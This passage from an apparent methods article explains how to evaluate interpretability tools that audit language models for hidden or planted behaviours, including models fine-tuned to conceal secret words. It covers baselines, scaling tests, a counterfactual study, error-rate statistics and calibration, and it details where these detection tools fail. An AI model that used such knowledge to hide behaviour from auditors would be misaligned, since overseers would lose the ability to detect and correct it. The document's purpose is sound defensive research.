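Auditors should also fix the scoring rule before they see any results. Someone who chose the rule afterwards could report either 48.2% or 13.1% for the LoRA reader tested on AuditBench.

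### Baselines that cannot see the answer

The simplest baseline is to give a language model the text that the target model read and ask it the same questions the tool is asked. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) for six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. A Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64%, and so did a copy without that training that read only the text. With a Ministral model, the text-only copy did better, averaging 68% against 61%. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a tool uses the activations.

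The baseline needs all the text up to the activations under study, because an activation can carry information from any of it. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked why a model was about to change course. A language model that read only the few tokens under study got none of 181 cases right, but with the user's prompt as well it got 51. An auditor who used only the baseline without the prompt would have credited the oracle with information that was in the prompt.

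Running the tool without activations shows which questions it can answer from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the published version of the same work, recommends this as a standard check. A stricter version uses facts that the tool knows but the target model doesn't. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested tools this way, the tools made up answers from their own knowledge.

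Auditors can also give the tool activations from the wrong input. If the wrong input is about something else entirely, the tool can pass by identifying the topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore use closely matched pairs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge reads one description and answers a question such as who lent the book. The score is

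ln(p_right / p_wrong)

where p_right is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after reading the description of the right input, and p_wrong is the same probability after reading the description of the other input. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.69. If both descriptions mention only that somebody lent a book, the score is 0.

Scores for the natural language autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained rose from roughly 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm-up to 1.2 to 2.4 a few hundred updates later, so their descriptions became more specific. But a tool can pass this test and still produce mostly unsupported statements. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, though a claim about the model's thinking could be true without appearing in the text.

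An untrained target network is another useful control, since labellers can score well on random networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a test for networks that solve physics equations, in which a result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the controls' results. The controls include five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations. Shuffling the labels was too weak a control because it destroyed their smoothness, so every smooth concept passed easily.

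Such controls are practical even for large models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some, such as rotating the activations at random, need at most one extra run of the model. Twenty random controls are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

If a tool's answers change when the text doesn't, that also shows the tool uses more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes applying an autoencoder's verbaliser, unchanged, to three copies of its base model, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. The prompt was the same for all three, but the verbaliser gave three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain.

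### Tests across sizes and families

Suppose a developer has labelled models with 1, 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and wants to use a tool on a 70-billion-parameter model. The developer could train the tool only on the 1- and 3-billion models and test it on the 14-billion ones. The increase from 3 to 14 billion is nearly fivefold, about the same as from 14 to 70 billion. Training on some models of every size and testing on the rest would not measure how well the tool works at a size it wasn't trained on.

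The developer should choose all the tool's settings before this test, using only information that would be available for the real target. Otherwise the test may make the tool look better or worse than it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that an oracle for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was 41% accurate with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% accurate with those from halfway. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a quarter of the way through was the best of the three depths they compared. An auditor who kept the smaller model's setting for the larger one might therefore reject a usable tool. Using the test answers to choose the best layer would lead the auditor to overestimate how well the tool works.

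The same test should leave out whole model families, training methods and behaviours, first one at a time and then together, since a real target may be unfamiliar in all these ways at once. Changing only the family can make a tool fail. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, and it answered none of the currency questions correctly, while a Llama model trained the same way answered 79% correctly.

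Developers sometimes plot a tool's scores at several sizes and extend the trend. This is weaker than testing at the size of use, as results from Anthropic's released autoencoders show. Each had been trained for its own target. Lek and colleagues used the descriptions to predict whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification:

| Target model | Score for predicting behaviour | Accuracy on facts about the text |
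|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 82.7 | 79.4% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 83.4 | 84.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 84.1 | 85.7% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 65.1 | 82.7% |

Extending the trend in the first three scores would give about 85 for the 70-billion-parameter model, roughly 20 points too high. The models come from three families, so size may not have caused the drop, but an auditor extending a trend would often face the same uncertainty. The Llama autoencoder scored normally on facts about the text, so testing only those facts would have missed the problem.

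A trend in scores across smaller models is useful only if whatever produced it continues at larger sizes, and those scores cannot show whether it will. If a mechanism appears only in larger models, as planning did in Qwen, the smaller models provide no examples of the tool handling it. Testing the tool on a model as large as the one it will be used on removes the need to assume that the trend continues, but only for the behaviours tested.

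Such a test needs a few labels on the large model. The developer can get them by planting behaviours in copies of that model, preferably with several training methods. These labels are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve most of them for the final test instead of training the tool on them.

### Tests that need no labels

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually implies that some change would alter that behaviour. The auditor can write down this prediction and then test it by making the change, as Hanna and Ameisen did when they switched off planning features. The auditor also needs to try random changes of the same size and check for damage to other tasks, as in the necessity and specificity checks for circuits. If the prediction holds, the explanation helps control the model, but the change may have worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

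Auditors can also change the target's earlier reasoning and check whether the tool's answer changes to match. Jakkli and colleagues introduced a different mistake into a model's reasoning without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all eight, it repeated a word from just before those tokens, so it may only have recovered nearby text.

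*Counterfactual prediction* tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input, so it doesn't require knowing the true cause of the model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. A predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and an altered input, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation. Running the model on the altered input shows which guesses were right, and any improvement measures the explanation's value.

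### The August 2026 counterfactual study

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this approach to test three kinds of interpretability tool on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their main target was a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, and they repeated the test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They collected test cases in four steps:

1. The target answered 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
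2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred at least 30% of the time.
3. An agent edited each prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new answers to each version.
4. A judge scored how well these experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the researchers kept only the well-supported investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

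The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had thought each edit worth testing. After removing vague, unreliable or confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen.

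A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times. The activation oracle answered its questions about part of the conversation, the natural language autoencoder described chosen activations, and the sparse autoencoder listed the most active features with their descriptions. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on Gemma:

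| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen either, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Varying the number of tool calls or activations changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

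The tools' output did affect the predictor's verdicts. The natural language autoencoder changed the verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. This cut accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The autoencoder's descriptions often included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. They explicitly gave the cause for 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma was asked about streamers' goals and looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, which misled the predictor. It had answered correctly when given only the conversation.

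Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for the tools because they often show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in it. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, may be an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools had been trained for the models they were tested on, so a gap in model size can't explain the failure.

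The study tests whether tools help people choose between explanations, not whether they help suggest new ones. It covers only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, and it didn't let the predictors intervene on the model, since that could reveal the answer. The tools may be more useful for questions that no such experiment can settle, but nobody can check them this way on those questions.

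The researchers also tested whether natural language autoencoders were needed to generate the explanations in four published case studies, including the one about answering in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The autoencoder may still have helped its users choose the right guess, but these cases are weaker evidence that it finds causes people would otherwise miss.

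The experiments can also provide answers about natural behaviour to use in training. The researchers trained the Qwen3 model and a 397-billion-parameter model to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both did about as well as Opus did when reading the same conversations, including on prompts from a different source. The larger model had conducted its own investigations, so a more capable model isn't needed to supply the labels.

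### How many cases are enough

If a tool's true error rate is p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n independent cases. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this *rule of three* for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a particular side effect. A tool with a perfect score on 56 independent cases could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence.

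The usual formula for a margin of error is misleading here, because it gives a margin of zero when there are no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests instead. Real results are seldom perfect. For example, the introspection adapter failed to reveal the behaviour in 6 of AuditBench's 56 models, or 11%. Even if those models were independent, an exact calculation puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 20%.

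They are not independent, because they share 14 behaviours, with four models for each. A tool that recognises one flattering model may well recognise the other three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for related cases. When every group has m cases, it amounts to replacing n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between results in the same group. For a perfect score on 56 models with m = 4, the limits are:

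| Correlation within a behaviour | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 13% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

On one reading test, Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the margin of error. An auditor can't estimate r from a perfect score, because every result is the same, so they have to assume a value. Testing more behaviours is therefore better than testing more versions of the same ones.

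False alarms require a separate calculation. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's false alarm rate is within the 0.95% limit from the earlier one-in-a-hundred example, auditors would need to test it on about 315 independent clean models and get no false alarms.

Miller recommends comparing a tool with a baseline by running both on the same cases and analysing the difference on each one. This usually makes the comparison more precise because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. None of these calculations measures how well the tool works on behaviours unlike those tested, however many cases there are.

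### Confidence and abstention

A tool is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of measuring the confidence of four activation oracles for models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to hide one of 20 secret words.

The oracles' own confidence ratings were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time. Asking the same question 20 times and using the share of answers that agreed worked better. This method has a setting for how much the answers vary. The best value differed between oracles, but five labelled secret words were enough to choose it.

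The oracles did best when they had to choose from a list of the 20 words. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were correct. But an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour wouldn't have such a list to give them.

A tool can also *abstain*, giving no answer when its confidence is low. Bauer and colleagues asked their oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the questions answered. A report should give both figures, since the hardest behaviours to detect may be among the unanswered cases. An auditor should not treat abstention as a sign that a model is safe.

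Calibration on planted behaviours may not hold for natural ones. Even methods with formal guarantees, such as *conformal prediction*, have this weakness. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) note in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that the guarantee can fail when the new cases come from a different source.

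*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves how much a shift can weaken such a guarantee. Let ρ be the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new settings. A 90% guarantee falls to no less than 90% minus ρ, so with a ρ of 0.3 it is only 60%. If a classifier can almost always tell planted behaviours from natural ones, ρ is close to 1 and the guarantee is worthless. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes training a second model to estimate the first one's reliability, but this requires new labels from the target setting.

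### An illustrative audit plan

The tool and results in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has trained an activation reader on 2,000 models from two families, each with 1 to 14 billion parameters and planted behaviours. A safety team wants to use the reader on fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-parameter model from a third family. To adapt it, the team would fit only a map between the models' activations on unlabelled text.

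1. **Claim.** The reader identifies the hidden behaviour in at least 80% of modified models and reports one in at most 5% of clean models. The team will use it only to decide which models people investigate first.
2. **Baselines.** The team compares the reader with a language model that has only the target's conversations. It also runs the reader with no activations and with activations from a different modified model. It stops if the reader doesn't clearly beat all three.
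3. **Shift.** The developer retrains the reader on models of up to 3 billion parameters and tests it on the 14-billion ones. Further tests leave out a family, a training method or a group of behaviours. The team also checks the coverage score, since a low one would be a reason not to trust the map.
4. **Labels at full size.** The team plants 70 different behaviours in copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, one in each, using several training methods. It uses ten to set the confidence threshold and keeps 60 for the final test. The reader must get at least 54 of those 60 right, counting abstentions as misses, to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 80%. It must also raise no false alarms on 60 different clean models, fine-tuned on harmless data.
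5. **Natural behaviour.** The team investigates 300 unexpected behaviours in the target by editing prompts. At the $1.90 or so that each investigation cost Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, this would take about $570, plus the cost of running the target. The team then tests whether the reader helps predict the results.

Suppose the reader passes the first four steps, with 56 of 60 planted behaviours correct and no false alarms, but doesn't help in the fifth. The team could use it to choose which fine-tuned models to investigate first. If one model in a hundred has a hidden behaviour and the reader only just meets the claimed rates, about 14% of its flags would be correct, so people would have to check each one. The team could not use the reader to clear a model for release, because they would have no evidence that it detects behaviours nobody planted.
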